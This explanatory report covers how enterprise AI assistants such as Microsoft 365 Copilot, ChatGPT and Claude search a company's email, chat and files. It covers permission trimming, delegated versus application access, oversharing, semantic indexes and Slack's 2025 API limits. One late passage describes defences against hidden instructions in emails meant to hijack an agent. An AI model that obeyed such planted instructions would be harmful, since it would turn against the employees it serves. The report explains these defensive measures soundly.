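# Enterprise AI assistants with broad read access to email, chat and document stores

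## What an AI assistant can read at work, and why the breadth matters

An enterprise AI assistant is software, built on a large language model, that uses a company's own records to answer employees' questions and sometimes carry out tasks for them. These records include email, chat, meeting transcripts, shared documents and spreadsheets. Companies now often give the assistant broad read access, meaning permission to search and open much or all of this material, because the answer to a question at work is often spread across the files of people who have never compared them. But those files also contain salaries, legal advice and complaints about colleagues, and a company may not know exactly who can open which files.

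A sales manager at a hypothetical thermostat maker asks the assistant why a new model came out in May instead of March. A supplier had emailed the purchasing department to warn that a chip would arrive six weeks late. In a chat thread, two engineers agreed to use a different chip and noted that they would have to repeat a safety test. The lab's booking spreadsheet, which is kept in another company's online product, shows no free slot before late April. Purchasing blames the supplier, the engineers think they solved the supplier's problem, and the lab's staff don't know that a launch was waiting. Only someone who reads all three records can see that the late chip led the engineers to use a different one, which required a new safety test, which had to wait for a free slot at the lab.

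### From the question to the answer

The language model was not trained on the firm's email, so the assistant relies on retrieval. It finds passages relevant to the request and gives them to the model before the model answers. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, describes the usual pattern as a search for the documents closest in meaning to the question, followed by an answer that the model generates from them. The model doesn't receive anything the search misses, so matching by meaning matters. A question about a delayed launch, for example, may share few words with an email about late chips. To find such matches, an assistant can use a semantic index, a searchable store that represents text as numbers so that software can compare meaning as well as wording.

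Answering a question may take several searches, each depending on the last. For example, a supplier's email might give a part number, a chat search for that number might find the engineers' thread, and the thread might mention a repeat test, which leads to the laboratory's bookings. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own next steps towards a goal, can follow these links. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that this makes permissions hard to set in advance, since an agent may discover which file it needs only after it has read another. An administrator who grants too little access stops the agent partway, and one who grants access to everything exposes far more than the question required. Broad read access lets the agent find the files it needs, but with more exposure.

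The laboratory's spreadsheet sits in another company's product, so the assistant also needs a connector, software that lets it search or copy the data there. Some Microsoft connectors copy outside data into Microsoft's own index, and others fetch it live when someone asks. The live connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking language models to outside data and tools. It leads in adoption, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025). The choice between copying and fetching affects security because a copy is a second place from which the bookings can leak. A copy can also outlast the permission to read the original, as Zhou and Zhang note of stored results in general.

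Before search results reach the model, permission trimming removes any items the person asking isn't allowed to open. Company search engines did this before AI assistants existed. Microsoft's *Enterprise Search Security Model*, documentation for an older search product, describes the process. The software stores each item's access rules with its content when it builds the index. When someone searches, it checks that person's identity against the stored rules for every hit and drops the items that fail. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes the same principle, but the filter depends on permission data already in the index. The software can collect this data automatically from some sources. For others, a developer has to supply it with the content, and if the developer gets it wrong, the trimming will be wrong too.

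Trimming also changes answers. The sales manager cannot open the purchasing department's mail, so the search results omit the supplier's warning, and the assistant works only from the chat thread and the spreadsheet. It reports that the engineers switched chips and then had to wait for the laboratory, which is true but puts the blame on the wrong people. Since the trimmed email never reached the model, the answer may contain no hint that anything is missing. A purchasing manager who asked the same question would get a different account.

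*AGL-1* calls for a stricter test than trimming, in which the system would check whether a person may use a document for the purpose at hand. A personnel officer might then be able to open a medical note to arrange sick leave, but not to write a reference. Ordinary file permissions can't make this distinction because they record only who may open a file.

### Whose permissions the assistant uses

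So far the assistant has been reading with the sales manager's own rights. This is called delegated access, where the assistant acts as a signed-in person and can open only what that person can open. With application access, the assistant has its own identity, and an administrator decides what it can access. Microsoft gives the example of a permission to read all files. An application with the delegated form can read only the files the signed-in user could already open, while one with the application form can read every file in the tenant, the organisation's separate area within a cloud service. Usually only an administrator or the owner of the service in question can approve application access.

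Application access has ordinary uses. Backups run at night with nobody signed in, and no single employee's rights would fit an agent that compiles a weekly report for a whole department. But application access also removes the limit that an employee's own rights place on what a request can return. If the thermostat firm gives an agent its own account with access to all mail so that it can answer questions about delays, the agent can use the supplier's email to answer the sales manager, unless somebody has built a separate check on who is asking. South's white paper recommends that an agent's permissions match those of the people who will receive its output, which here would mean trimming the results to what the sales manager is allowed to read.

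Delegated access can also expose information when more than one person is present. If the purchasing manager asks the assistant the question in a chat channel that the sales team also reads, the assistant may open purchasing's mail on the manager's behalf and then post the contents to everyone. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval should respect the access rights of all users in the interaction, since otherwise restricted text enters the model's context and then its reply. South adds that the common standards for signing in and delegating permission were built around individuals, and that no popular protocol yet supports an agent shared by a team.

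Both problems come from treating permission to read information as permission to use it in any way. Zhou and Zhang define a person's authority as everything they may reach and do, a permission as covering one particular operation, and a grant as passing part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. By these definitions, a person can have access to a document without necessarily having authority to send it on. Employees mostly observe that distinction by habit, as when a manager reads a salary table and does not paste it into a group chat, but an assistant has to get it from its design or instructions. It may also be hard to tell from the logs whether the assistant or the user made a request, because in many current systems, as South notes, the two are recorded in the same way.

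### How file permissions work, and how they loosen

With delegated access, the user's file permissions determine what the assistant can read. In most office systems, each folder or document has a list of the people and groups who can open it and what each can do with it. Whoever creates a document normally owns it and can share it with others. Because naming people one by one is tedious, most access is granted through groups. In SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, a site can have owners, who run it; members, who add and edit material; and visitors, who mostly read. According to Microsoft's *Sharing and permissions in the SharePoint modern experience*, someone who joins a site, group or team can open all of the site's content, even if they needed only one schedule.

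Permissions also pass downwards. A folder inherits its access rules from the level above it, and a document from its folder, unless someone breaks the inheritance for that item. Microsoft supports such exceptions but recommends managing access through groups, which are far easier to administer. The weakness of inheritance is that people can share a document without realising it. If a manager saves a list of planned redundancies in a folder that is open to the whole department, everyone in the department can open the list.

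Sharing links grant access regardless of group membership. A file's owner can create a link that works for named people only, for anyone inside the organisation, or for anyone who has the link. The last kind requires no sign-in, and Microsoft warns that nobody can audit its use.

Over the years, these mechanisms leave people with more and more access. An employee who changes jobs asks for new access at once because the work depends on it, but the old access stays because it causes nobody any trouble. Someone who fills in for an absent manager may keep the manager's rights after the manager returns. Security researchers call this permission creep. It is hard to see because one person can have access to the same folder through several groups, so removing them from one group changes nothing. People also forget what they have stored and with whom they shared it. The result is oversharing, where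 more people can access material than its owner intended or the work requires. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint permissions to prevent oversharing of data* attributes oversharing to well-meaning staff who overlook permissions or choose convenience over security.

Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues (2009) argued in *Laissez-faire File Sharing* that taking sharing decisions away from staff and letting administrators set strict rules backfires. When a shared file system gets in the way, people send attachments, carry files on USB sticks or lend each other passwords, and the company loses its record of who has seen what. They proposed leaving the choice with the document's owner, who should be able to give access to anyone, see easily who has it, and change it with little effort. This need not loosen permissions, because an owner who can add a colleague in seconds has less reason to open the file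 to everyone at the start, and administrators can still set cautious defaults.

Their evidence is good on the workarounds, which several interview studies had documented, but thinner on the remedy, which was still in development when they wrote. In 2009, owners could also safely assume that a carelessly shared file would do little harm, because a colleague had to know it existed, or stumble on it, before reading it. Once an AI assistant searches everything its user may open, a permission that nobody had noticed for years can expose the file.

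### What people know and what they write down

Johnson and colleagues took their case for the owner's judgement from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the ground that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. He distinguished scientific knowledge, which experts can collect, from "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is idle, that there is surplus stock to draw on, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. This is situated knowledge, meaning knowledge of particular people, places, projects and circumstances, and almost everyone has some that nobody else has. Hayek thought it could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences may matter to the decision, and because circumstances change from day to day.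 He concluded that decisions that depend on it had to stay with the "man on the spot", who would learn from prices the little he needed to know about the rest of the economy.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, was concerned with knowledge that resists being put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the examples of a cyclist who cannot say how he keeps his balance, a person who recognizes a familiar face without being able to list its features, and a doctor who learned to diagnose more at the bedside than from textbooks. Polanyi explained these cases by what a person attends to. The doctor relies on many small signs while attending to the illness, and if she turns her attention to the signs themselves, she loses sight of what they add up to. Polanyi allowed that study can bring some of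 the signs to light, but a pupil who has learned the separate movements of a skill still has to find the knack of combining them, which no instruction supplies. In everyday use, tacit knowledge has a slightly wider meaning: know-how that its holder has not put into words, or cannot. The difference matters to a company because an interview or a handover note may capture know-how that people could have written down but didn't.

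Situated and tacit knowledge overlap, but some situated knowledge is easy to write down, like the supplier's warning about the chip, and some tacit knowledge is general, like how to balance on a bicycle. Hayek's point about statistics is somewhat weaker here, because he imagined a central board that receives totals and averages, whereas an assistant with broad read access can read the particular messages. His point about the man on the spot holds up better, because much of what that person knows is never put in a message. At the thermostat company, the head of product could have pressed the laboratory for an earlier slot, but chose not to after a brief conversation in the corridor with a senior engineer. The engineer distrusted the new chip and could not have said exactly why. Neither the conversation nor the distrust is in any file. People now disagree about whether an AI could run a firm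 without such knowledge.

### Three questions

How much information an assistant of this kind can use depends on three things. The first is what it can open, which depends on the form of access and the state of the firm's permissions. The second is how much of that material it can find and piece together, which depends on the retrieval and the model. The third is how much of what matters was ever recorded. Changing the software can't fill gaps in the record, though changing working habits might.

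When an assistant finds no answer, the person asking usually cannot tell which of the three causes is responsible. If it finds nothing about the laboratory slot, the sales manager may lack permission to see the answer, the search may have missed it, or it may not be written down, in which case the manager needs to ask the head of product. *Orbit AI* (2026) poses questions about a made-up workplace of documents, tasks and chat messages. It sorts them by whether the answer lies in one source, has to be assembled from several, or is absent from the workspace, in which case the assistant should decline to answer. The test's designers know which answers are absent because they wrote the workplace themselves, but nobody in a real company has a list of such questions.

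## Microsoft 365 Copilot: how an assistant is given a company's files and mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office products, which include Word, Outlook for mail, Teams for chat and meetings, and SharePoint for shared files. Companies that buy it usually already keep their mail and documents on Microsoft's servers, so they are mainly paying for a new way to search them.

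*Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and grows each week by 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files. Spataro, who writes for Microsoft, argues that giving a model access to all this isn't enough, because the hard part is finding what matters for the task. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it sells search technology, but the way Copilot handles a request supports the claim. The language model runs in the middle of the process, and much of the rest is searching.

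### One request, step by step

Suppose the thermostat maker uses Microsoft 365, and the sales manager asks Copilot in Teams why the new model came out in May instead of March. Teams sends the question to Copilot, a service that Microsoft runs for all its customers. Copilot searches with the permissions of the signed-in user, which makes this delegated access. Microsoft stresses in its description of the architecture that Copilot cannot see the whole tenant just because it runs inside Microsoft 365.

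Before passing the question to the language model, Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the common interface software uses to reach a tenant's mail, calendars, chats, files and staff directory. Graph also holds signals about who works with whom, which Microsoft uses to rank results, so a document from a close colleague may appear above a stranger's. Copilot queries the semantic index in the same step. Permission trimming applies to both searches and removes the supplier's email to purchasing at this point.

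Copilot then adds what it has found to the question and sends this longer prompt to the model. Microsoft calls this process grounding. A manager who types fifteen words may therefore send the model several pages of chat and project notes without seeing them. Copilot normally chooses the model according to the task, but employees can pick one from OpenAI or Anthropic if their company allows it. Microsoft says it does not use prompts, responses or indexed data to train the underlying models.

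The model's answer goes back to Copilot, which consults Graph and the index a second time before the manager sees anything. According to a Microsoft training module, this stage includes further grounding searches, "responsible AI" checks, reviews for security, compliance and privacy, and writing any commands the app needs to carry out. The list doesn't explain what would make an answer fail a review, and Microsoft's architecture article omits the second pass, so it would be unwise to rely on this pass to catch a salary figure that the manager had permission to view. Copilot then returns the reply to Teams and saves the exchange in the manager's chat history.

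### Matching by distance

Microsoft's software builds the semantic index by turning text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, and a person could not say what any one of them stands for. To show the arithmetic, suppose a vector has only three numbers, which measure how much a text is about lateness, product releases and social events. Suppose also that the purchasing manager, who can open the supplier's email, asks the question.

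| Text | Lateness | Product release | Social event | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did the thermostat launch slip?" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "The chips will reach you six weeks late" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "Photos from the launch party" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the lengths of both vectors. All the vectors here have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The similarity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.80 for the supplier's email and 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36 for the party photos. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, which gives 0.20 for the email and 0.64 for the photos. A search for matching words would have ranked the photos above the email, since only the photos share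 the word "launch" with the question.

In Microsoft's example, a user searches for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The index widens the search to related words such as "elated" and "amazed", which the user may not have thought of.

Copilot still matches words as well as meaning. Similarity in meaning doesn't help it find a part number, and a nearly identical number usually belongs to the wrong part. Copilot also relies on word matching for file types that the semantic index leaves out. Microsoft lists Word, PowerPoint, PDF, OneNote and web pages as supported, but not Excel workbooks. If the laboratory kept its bookings in an Excel sheet containing only dates, initials and "Chamber 2", few words in the sheet would match a question about a late launch.

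Closeness in meaning is also only a rough guide to usefulness. The March launch plan and the May plan that replaced it would have almost the same position in the index, and the model can't tell from their cosine similarity which one the company followed. Patton (2026), in *A closer look at Work IQ*, describes the index as producing a limited set of candidates for later processing. If the old plan is in that set, it may displace another document.

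### Two levels of index

Microsoft keeps one semantic index for the whole tenant and a personal one for each user with a Copilot licence. The tenant index covers text-based files in SharePoint and data that connectors copy from other companies' products. Microsoft offers more than 100 ready-made connectors for products such as Salesforce, Jira and Google Drive. Live connectors, which Microsoft calls federated and offers only in preview, add nothing to the index.

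The personal index covers the user's mailbox and a working set of files that the user has written, shared or commented on, or in which someone has mentioned them. Microsoft (2023) told customers that the index is stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. A table in the current documentation lists user-level indexing as supported, although a sentence on the same page, probably outdated, still describes it as coming "in time".

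The same table marks three kinds of mailbox as unsupported: shared mailboxes, such as a purchasing address that several buyers read; delegated mailboxes, which one person opens on behalf of another, as a secretary does for a director; and archived mail. Microsoft has since loosened the restriction on the first two. Its *Use Copilot in shared mailboxes and delegate mailboxes*, last updated in February 2026, says that the Copilot app can summarise and search such a mailbox if the user names it in the prompt. For a delegated mailbox, the user also needs full access, not just permission for a few folders.

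In April 2026, Microsoft also began to let customers working in a shared or delegated Outlook mailbox ask Copilot about that mailbox as if it were their own, according to its *Copilot Chat available in shared and delegate mailboxes*. Microsoft says this version does respect permissions for individual folders.

The most likely way to reconcile this with the table is that Copilot reads these mailboxes by other means when a user points it at them, and that they remain outside the semantic index. If the thermostat company's supplier had sent the warning to a shared purchasing address, a buyer with that mailbox open could ask about late chips and get the email. But if the same buyer asked a general question about the launch from Teams, the answer might leave out the warning, even though the buyer is allowed to read it.

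New material reaches the two indexes at different speeds. Microsoft says its software indexes a document for the person who created it almost at once, but adds new files on shared SharePoint sites only once a day. When somebody edits a file that is already in an index, the index is updated immediately. If an engineer saves a test report to the team's site on Monday, Copilot may not be able to find it by meaning for a colleague until Tuesday, but corrections made on Wednesday will be indexed immediately.

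### What a company-wide link does

According to Microsoft's documentation, a file shared by a link that works for the whole company is added to a person's own index only when that person opens the link, and the link does not put the file into the tenant index. This contradicts a common warning that any file shared this way will immediately turn up in everyone's Copilot answers.

The reason is how files qualify for the tenant index. Microsoft says in training material that the index includes SharePoint files that at least two people can open "via site inheritance", meaning through their access to the site. Access through a link isn't inherited from the site, so it doesn't count.

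Say a personnel manager at the thermostat company keeps a salary table in a private folder, makes a link that works for all 4,000 employees, and emails it to three colleagues. Once those three open it, Copilot can use the table when it answers them or the manager, but not when it answers the other 3,996 employees, even though the link would work for them too. If one of the three pastes the link into a company-wide channel, everyone who clicks it adds the table to their own personal index. Months later, some of those people may have forgotten opening the file and be surprised to see a colleague's salary in an answer.

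The warning does apply if the manager makes a different mistake and saves the table on a SharePoint site that the whole company can read. The file inherits the site's permissions, so everyone has access and the file qualifies for the tenant index. Once the daily update has run, it can appear in anyone's answer, even if that person never received or clicked a link. The two choices look much alike to the manager, since in both cases "everyone can open it".

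Some files are already in the tenant index when somebody creates a company-wide link to them. A budget, for example, might be there because the twelve members of the finance site can open it. Microsoft's wording suggests that people outside finance would still have to open the link before Copilot used the budget for them, but the rule as written deals with how a file gets into the index, and this one is already there. A company with sensitive files like this would do well to test what Copilot does from an ordinary employee's account.

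### Keeping a site out

Administrators cannot turn off semantic indexing, which Microsoft treats as part of Microsoft 365's ordinary search and starts automatically. They can exclude particular SharePoint sites by going to "Search and offline availability" in a site's settings and choosing "No" for whether the site may appear in search results.

Excluding a site removes it from both ordinary search and the semantic index, and Microsoft offers no way to choose only one. If the company excludes its payroll site, the payroll staff lose search results from their own files. The setting also affects only the tenant index, so a spreadsheet or letter that a payroll clerk worked on last week may still be in the clerk's personal index. Microsoft recommends exclusion only for sensitive material such as payroll and personnel records, and only for companies that don't have its separate data loss prevention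 product, which can apply rules to individual files.

A less drastic method, called Restricted Content Discovery, hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search but leaves it in the index. The company's lawyers can therefore still search the site for documents they need in a court case, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. Permissions don't change, so anyone who could open a file before can still open it if they know where it is. In effect, carelessly shared files are again protected by being hard to find, as they were before AI assistants.

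Hiding a site with more than 500,000 items may take over a week, because the change has to work through the index. A new file on a shared site becomes searchable in about a day. An administrator who discovers an overshared site on the day Copilot launches therefore can't count on hiding it that day. The method also doesn't work on OneDrive, where employees keep their individual files.

Until the summer of 2026, Copilot could still find a file on a hidden site for a user who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would close this gap and also remove Copilot's buttons and menus from hidden sites. *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), an article in Office 365 for IT Pros, a publication for administrators, reports that the change was reaching customers by August. It describes the old behaviour as a corner case and says the change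 should have no dramatic effect. That seems right for most staff, since the gap only let them find files they had recently handled.

Microsoft warns that hiding too much leaves Copilot with less to draw on and makes its answers incomplete or wrong. It presents the setting as a temporary measure while site owners correct the permissions. For firms that trust very few of their permissions, Microsoft also offers the reverse, Restricted SharePoint Search. Administrators list the sites they have checked, and company-wide search and Copilot use only those. Users can still reach files that they own or have opened before.

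### The same index for other companies' agents

Other software can also search the index, through an interface called the Retrieval API. An assistant from another company can send Microsoft a question and receive passages of text, which it then gives to its own language model. Microsoft opened a preview in 2025, with Accenture, Thomson Reuters and the oil company Petrobras among the early users. Thomson Reuters connected its legal assistant, CoCounsel, so that a lawyer could ask it to pull the indemnity clauses from a batch of contracts in SharePoint. Microsoft released the full version in November 2025, adding files from OneDrive and a relevance score for each passage (Microsoft, 2025).

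Without such an interface, Thomson Reuters would have had to copy its customers' contracts, split them into passages, build an index and reproduce every customer's permissions. The contracts now stay where they are. The search runs with the rights of the person signed in to the outside assistant, and Microsoft trims the results before sending them. Developers must request the Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All permissions. Their names sound alarmingly broad, but *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, explains that the API uses these permissions only in their delegated form.

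That article also shows results for a test query, "How to write PowerShell for Microsoft 365". PowerShell is Microsoft's language for administrators' scripts. A filter limited the search to Word documents last changed between November 2025 and January 2026. One result was a file on two ways to write such scripts, from which the API returned three passages with scores of about 0.79, 0.82 and 0.83. Microsoft defines the score as the cosine similarity between query and passage, adjusted to run from 0 to 1. Cosine similarity can be as low as −1, and the usual adjustment is to add 1 and halve the result. If Microsoft does the same, the supplier's email in the toy example would score 0.90 and the party photos 0.68, so a poor match can get a score that looks good.

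The limits are tight for an agent that uses the results of one search to choose the next. Each query covers a single source, so searching SharePoint, OneDrive and connector data takes three queries. A query returns at most 25 results, in no particular order, and Microsoft advises developers to give the model all the passages. Each user can make 200 requests an hour, which allows at most 5,000 results. That is far more than a person could read, but an agent that tries ten phrasings of every question will use up its requests quickly.

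Developers can add a filter that confines a search to, say, one client's document library, but if the filter contains a syntax error, the search runs without it. Microsoft illustrates the API with a consulting firm that must keep the documents of two competing clients apart. Permission trimming does this for a consultant who works for only one of them. A partner who oversees both accounts has permission to open both sets of files, so only the filter keeps them separate. A syntax error would then put one client's plans in front of the model while it prepares a meeting with the other.

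People who don't have Copilot can also use the index. According to Microsoft's *Pay-as-you-go consumption for the Copilot Retrieval API*, administrators can let employees without a licence search the tenant's shared data through other software, with a charge for each use. These employees cannot search OneDrive this way. No one can use the Retrieval API to search mail or Teams chats, although Copilot itself reads both.

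### Work IQ

Microsoft removed that last restriction in another way in 2026. It now groups the semantic index with several newer parts under the name Work IQ, which Patton describes as having three layers: data, context, and skills and tools. The context layer includes the index and Copilot's memory, which contains what users have asked it to remember and what it has inferred from their earlier chats. Copilot can therefore send the model remembered information as well as new search results with a request.

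Work IQ has its own interfaces for outside agents, which Microsoft scheduled for general release on 16 June (*Announcing the new Work IQ APIs*, 2026). The Context API gives an agent the material that Copilot would use to answer a question, instead of an answer. Another interface supplies tools for reading and changing data, which reach mail, calendars, chats, files, people and sites, according to Microsoft's *Work IQ overview*. An outside agent working for the purchasing manager could therefore read the supplier's warning, which the Retrieval API would not have returned. Each request still runs as a particular user and reaches only what that user may see. The customer pays by use, and employees don't need a Copilot licence.

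Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (November 2026) says that Copilot with Work IQ can "reason over 300 thousand artifacts every minute". It doesn't explain whether this is the rate for one request, one customer or the whole service. If it is for the whole service, it comes to about 3 billion items a week, less than 3 per cent of the 115 billion emails, messages and files that arrive in that time. In all three cases the figure measures volume, and a system can go through many documents without finding the one that explains why a launch was late.

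The same announcement includes changes that reduce delays. Copilot can now draw on the transcript of a Teams meeting during the meeting, and an agent can start work when a message arrives, without waiting for a question. Microsoft has also brought Work IQ to ChatGPT, whose business customers can install a plugin that lets it use their Outlook mail, Teams conversations and SharePoint files. Earlier in the year, Office 365 for IT Pros still counted access to this material as one of Copilot's main advantages over ChatGPT.

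As more agents read data and take actions, Microsoft has added controls that don't depend on the model behaving correctly. It separates permission to read from permission to act, and administrators can limit what agents do across the whole tenant, for instance by letting them create and edit files but never delete them. Before an agent reads an email, a second model that has no tools can rewrite the text to remove hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Each agent that a company has registered also has its own policy, which Work IQ checks on every call, so that a sales agent can access sales data but not personnel data. Because the check uses the agent's identity, it can deny the agent a file that its user is allowed to open.

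## Slack and outside assistants: live search, copied indexes and agents with their own accounts

Many companies keep their chat in Slack, which belongs to Salesforce, and their mail and files with Microsoft or Google. An assistant that searches all of these depends on several vendors, most of which sell assistants of their own. Until 2025, outside search companies often dealt with this by copying a customer's Slack messages into their own index. Slack then banned the practice and offered live search instead, in which the outside assistant sends Slack a query each time an employee asks something.

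### What Slack changed in 2025

On 29 May 2025, Slack announced new terms for its API, the interface through which other software reads and writes Slack data. The terms took effect immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). Slack lets an app give search results to a large language model to answer a question, but forbids training a model on them. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarises the terms as a ban on bulk exports, on lasting copies and indexes, and on using the data in large language models, but the last part is too broad.

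Slack also slowed down the two API methods that read a channel's messages and threads. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a commercial app that Slack hasn't reviewed for its Marketplace can make one request a minute, for at most 15 messages each time. Existing installations and Marketplace apps kept the old limits. A customer's own internal apps can still fetch 1,000 messages per request, at 50 or more requests a minute. If every request returned the maximum, an internal app making 50 requests a minute could copy a million messages in 20 minutes, while an unreviewed commercial app would need about 46 days.

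Slack's stated reason is that bulk copies can expose sensitive conversations and undermine its access controls, such as membership of private channels. Glean, which sells AI search across a firm's applications, told customers that access "on a query-by-query basis" would lock their data inside Slack and limit them to the quality of Slack's own search. National Law Review reports that many in the industry suspect Salesforce of reserving the data for its own AI products. Both motives may have contributed. The security risk is real, but it better explains the limits on unreviewed apps than the ban on reviewed vendors keeping an index that the customer has asked for.

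The timing gave critics another argument, because most outside vendors lost the old method of access several months before they could use the new one. *Salesforce Reportedly Blocks Rivals From Using Slack Data* (Carey, 2025) repeated a report that Slack had stopped other software firms from searching or storing its messages. Slack did mean to let them search, and *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (Slack, 2025) presented live search as the replacement for large exports. But in May only selected partners could use it. An early version, the Data Access API, was generally available by October, when Slack revised the terms again (Slack, 2025). The full release, now called the Real-time Search API, came on 17 February 2026, together with a Slack server for the Model Context Protocol (Slack, 2026).

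National Law Review also warned that companies with internal language models built on their Slack archives would have to redesign them. But Slack's October revision states that the section on live search applies only to third parties, and that the section on distributing apps outside the organisation never covered a customer's internal apps. A company can therefore probably still build its own index with its own software. Slack also has a separate interface for full exports, the Discovery API, but allows its use only for security and compliance, such as a legal case.

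### The rules for live search

According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, an app that uses live search acts for a signed-in employee and receives only what that employee can open. Once an administrator has installed the app, it can search public channels, including those the employee hasn't joined. For private channels and direct messages, the administrator must allow that type of access and the employee must then consent. The employee can withdraw consent later.

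Slack users can let an assistant search their direct messages without the consent of the other people in the conversation. If the purchasing manager does this, the assistant can read what the sales manager wrote to her, even if he objects.

When an employee uses an app inside Slack, the search results also depend on where the employee asks. In a public channel, the search returns only material from public channels, even if the employee has allowed more. In a private channel, it covers that channel and the public ones. In a channel shared with another company, it covers only that channel. These rules prevent much of the harm that can result when an assistant reads with one person's permissions and replies to a group. But they apply only to Slack's own content, so they wouldn't stop an assistant from posting an email it fetched through another connector.

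Developers may not store or copy search results, though the October terms added wording on temporary caching and legally required storage. They also may not use the search to collect data unrelated to a user's question.

Slack's search limits suit a person looking something up. The *assistant.search.context* method returns at most 20 results a page and normally allows 10 requests a minute for each employee, with each additional page counting as another request. Slack advises developers to make fewer than ten requests per question, and nine requests would return at most 180 results.

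Slack searches by meaning only if the customer's plan includes its AI search and the query is worded as a question, either starting with a word such as "what" or "how" or ending with a question mark. Otherwise it matches words and their variants, so "plan" finds "planning" but "revenue" doesn't find "profit". An agent that sends "Why did the thermostat launch slip?" might find the engineers' discussion of chips, while one that sends "thermostat launch delay" would probably miss it. Developers can write their agents to send full questions.

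### Copying in advance or asking at the time

Suppose the thermostat company's engineers discussed the replacement chip in a private Slack channel that the sales manager also belongs to. To build a copied index, a search company connects to Slack through an account that can read every channel the customer wants searched. Its software copies the messages and each channel's member list, turns the text into vectors and stores everything. When the sales manager asks about the launch, the software searches its own store and checks his name against the stored lists, without contacting Slack.

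With live search, the assistant holds a token, a digital pass that Slack issued when the sales manager signed in. The assistant turns his question into a query and sends it to Slack with the token. Slack searches the channels he can open at that moment and returns the best matches. If one looks promising, the assistant can fetch the rest of the thread, up to 100 messages per request and five requests a minute.

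The difference shows when somebody's access changes. If the sales manager leaves the private channel at ten in the morning and the copied index updates its membership lists at midnight, he can still get answers from the channel for 14 hours. Live search stops returning the channel's messages to him immediately. The same goes for messages a company deletes from Slack. OpenAI says they don't appear in ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT can access only what Slack makes available at the time of the request. A copied message stays in the index until the search company's software detects that the original has gone.

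A copied index is better for questions about the whole record. Software could go through three years of messages overnight and count how often each supplier delivered late, or find that two teams are waiting for the same test chamber. An assistant with live search would have to count late deliveries from 180 results, which may be a poor sample. It would probably never find the test chamber conflict, because nobody would think to ask about it.

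Glean's complaint about combining sources is weaker. An agent can search Slack, use a part number from the results to search Outlook, and give both sets of passages to the same model. But the outside company no longer controls the ranking. If Slack's search ranks the crucial thread 300th, a better model won't help, because it will never receive the thread.

Vendors now combine copied indexes with live search. Microsoft offers connectors of both kinds, and Google's Gemini Enterprise can either copy another product's data into Google's index or query the product live. Glean, which lists live search among its methods, now fetches Slack messages when a user asks a question, through the interface it had objected to. It includes private channels and direct messages only if the customer authorises them.

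### Who lets ChatGPT and Claude in

ChatGPT reads Slack with the employee's own access rights. According to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*, the Slack app is on by default on the Business plan, but on the Enterprise plan an administrator may have to enable it first. A company can also require its Slack administrator to approve the app's permissions. Each employee then signs in to Slack once. After that, ChatGPT can search Slack automatically when it seems relevant, even if the employee's question doesn't mention Slack. OpenAI warns that long research tasks may use up an employee's Slack allowance.

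SharePoint also requires a Microsoft administrator's approval. According to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, the ChatGPT administrator chooses what the app may do, and the Microsoft administrator grants the permissions it needs. The Microsoft administrator can only accept or reject the whole request, so any unwanted permissions have to be removed beforehand in ChatGPT's settings. The employee still has to connect an account, and the app can open only what that account can.

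A company may want ChatGPT to see only a few SharePoint sites. Microsoft offers a permission that limits an app to selected sites, but ChatGPT's live search doesn't support it. The company has to approve the wider delegated permissions and then list the allowed sites in ChatGPT. This can work well, but OpenAI's software enforces that list, while Microsoft enforces only the employee's ordinary permissions.

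OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a plugin that searches several connected products to produce one answer. Installing it gives no access by itself, since the employee must already have authorised the sources that require a personal sign-in. However, OpenAI says an administrator-managed Google Drive source can be available without an individual connection, so the employee may never see a consent screen.

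Claude, made by Anthropic, has a similar connector for Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, which uses delegated permissions. *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Anthropic has extended the connector from enterprise customers to every plan, including the free one. In a company with a Claude subscription, employees can connect only after the owner of the Claude account enables the connector and a Microsoft administrator consents for the whole organisation. The administrator can later withdraw a single permission, for example to block mail while leaving SharePoint open. According to Anthropic, the permissions include mail in shared mailboxes, so a buyer who connects Claude may be able to search the purchasing mailbox that Copilot's semantic index leaves out.

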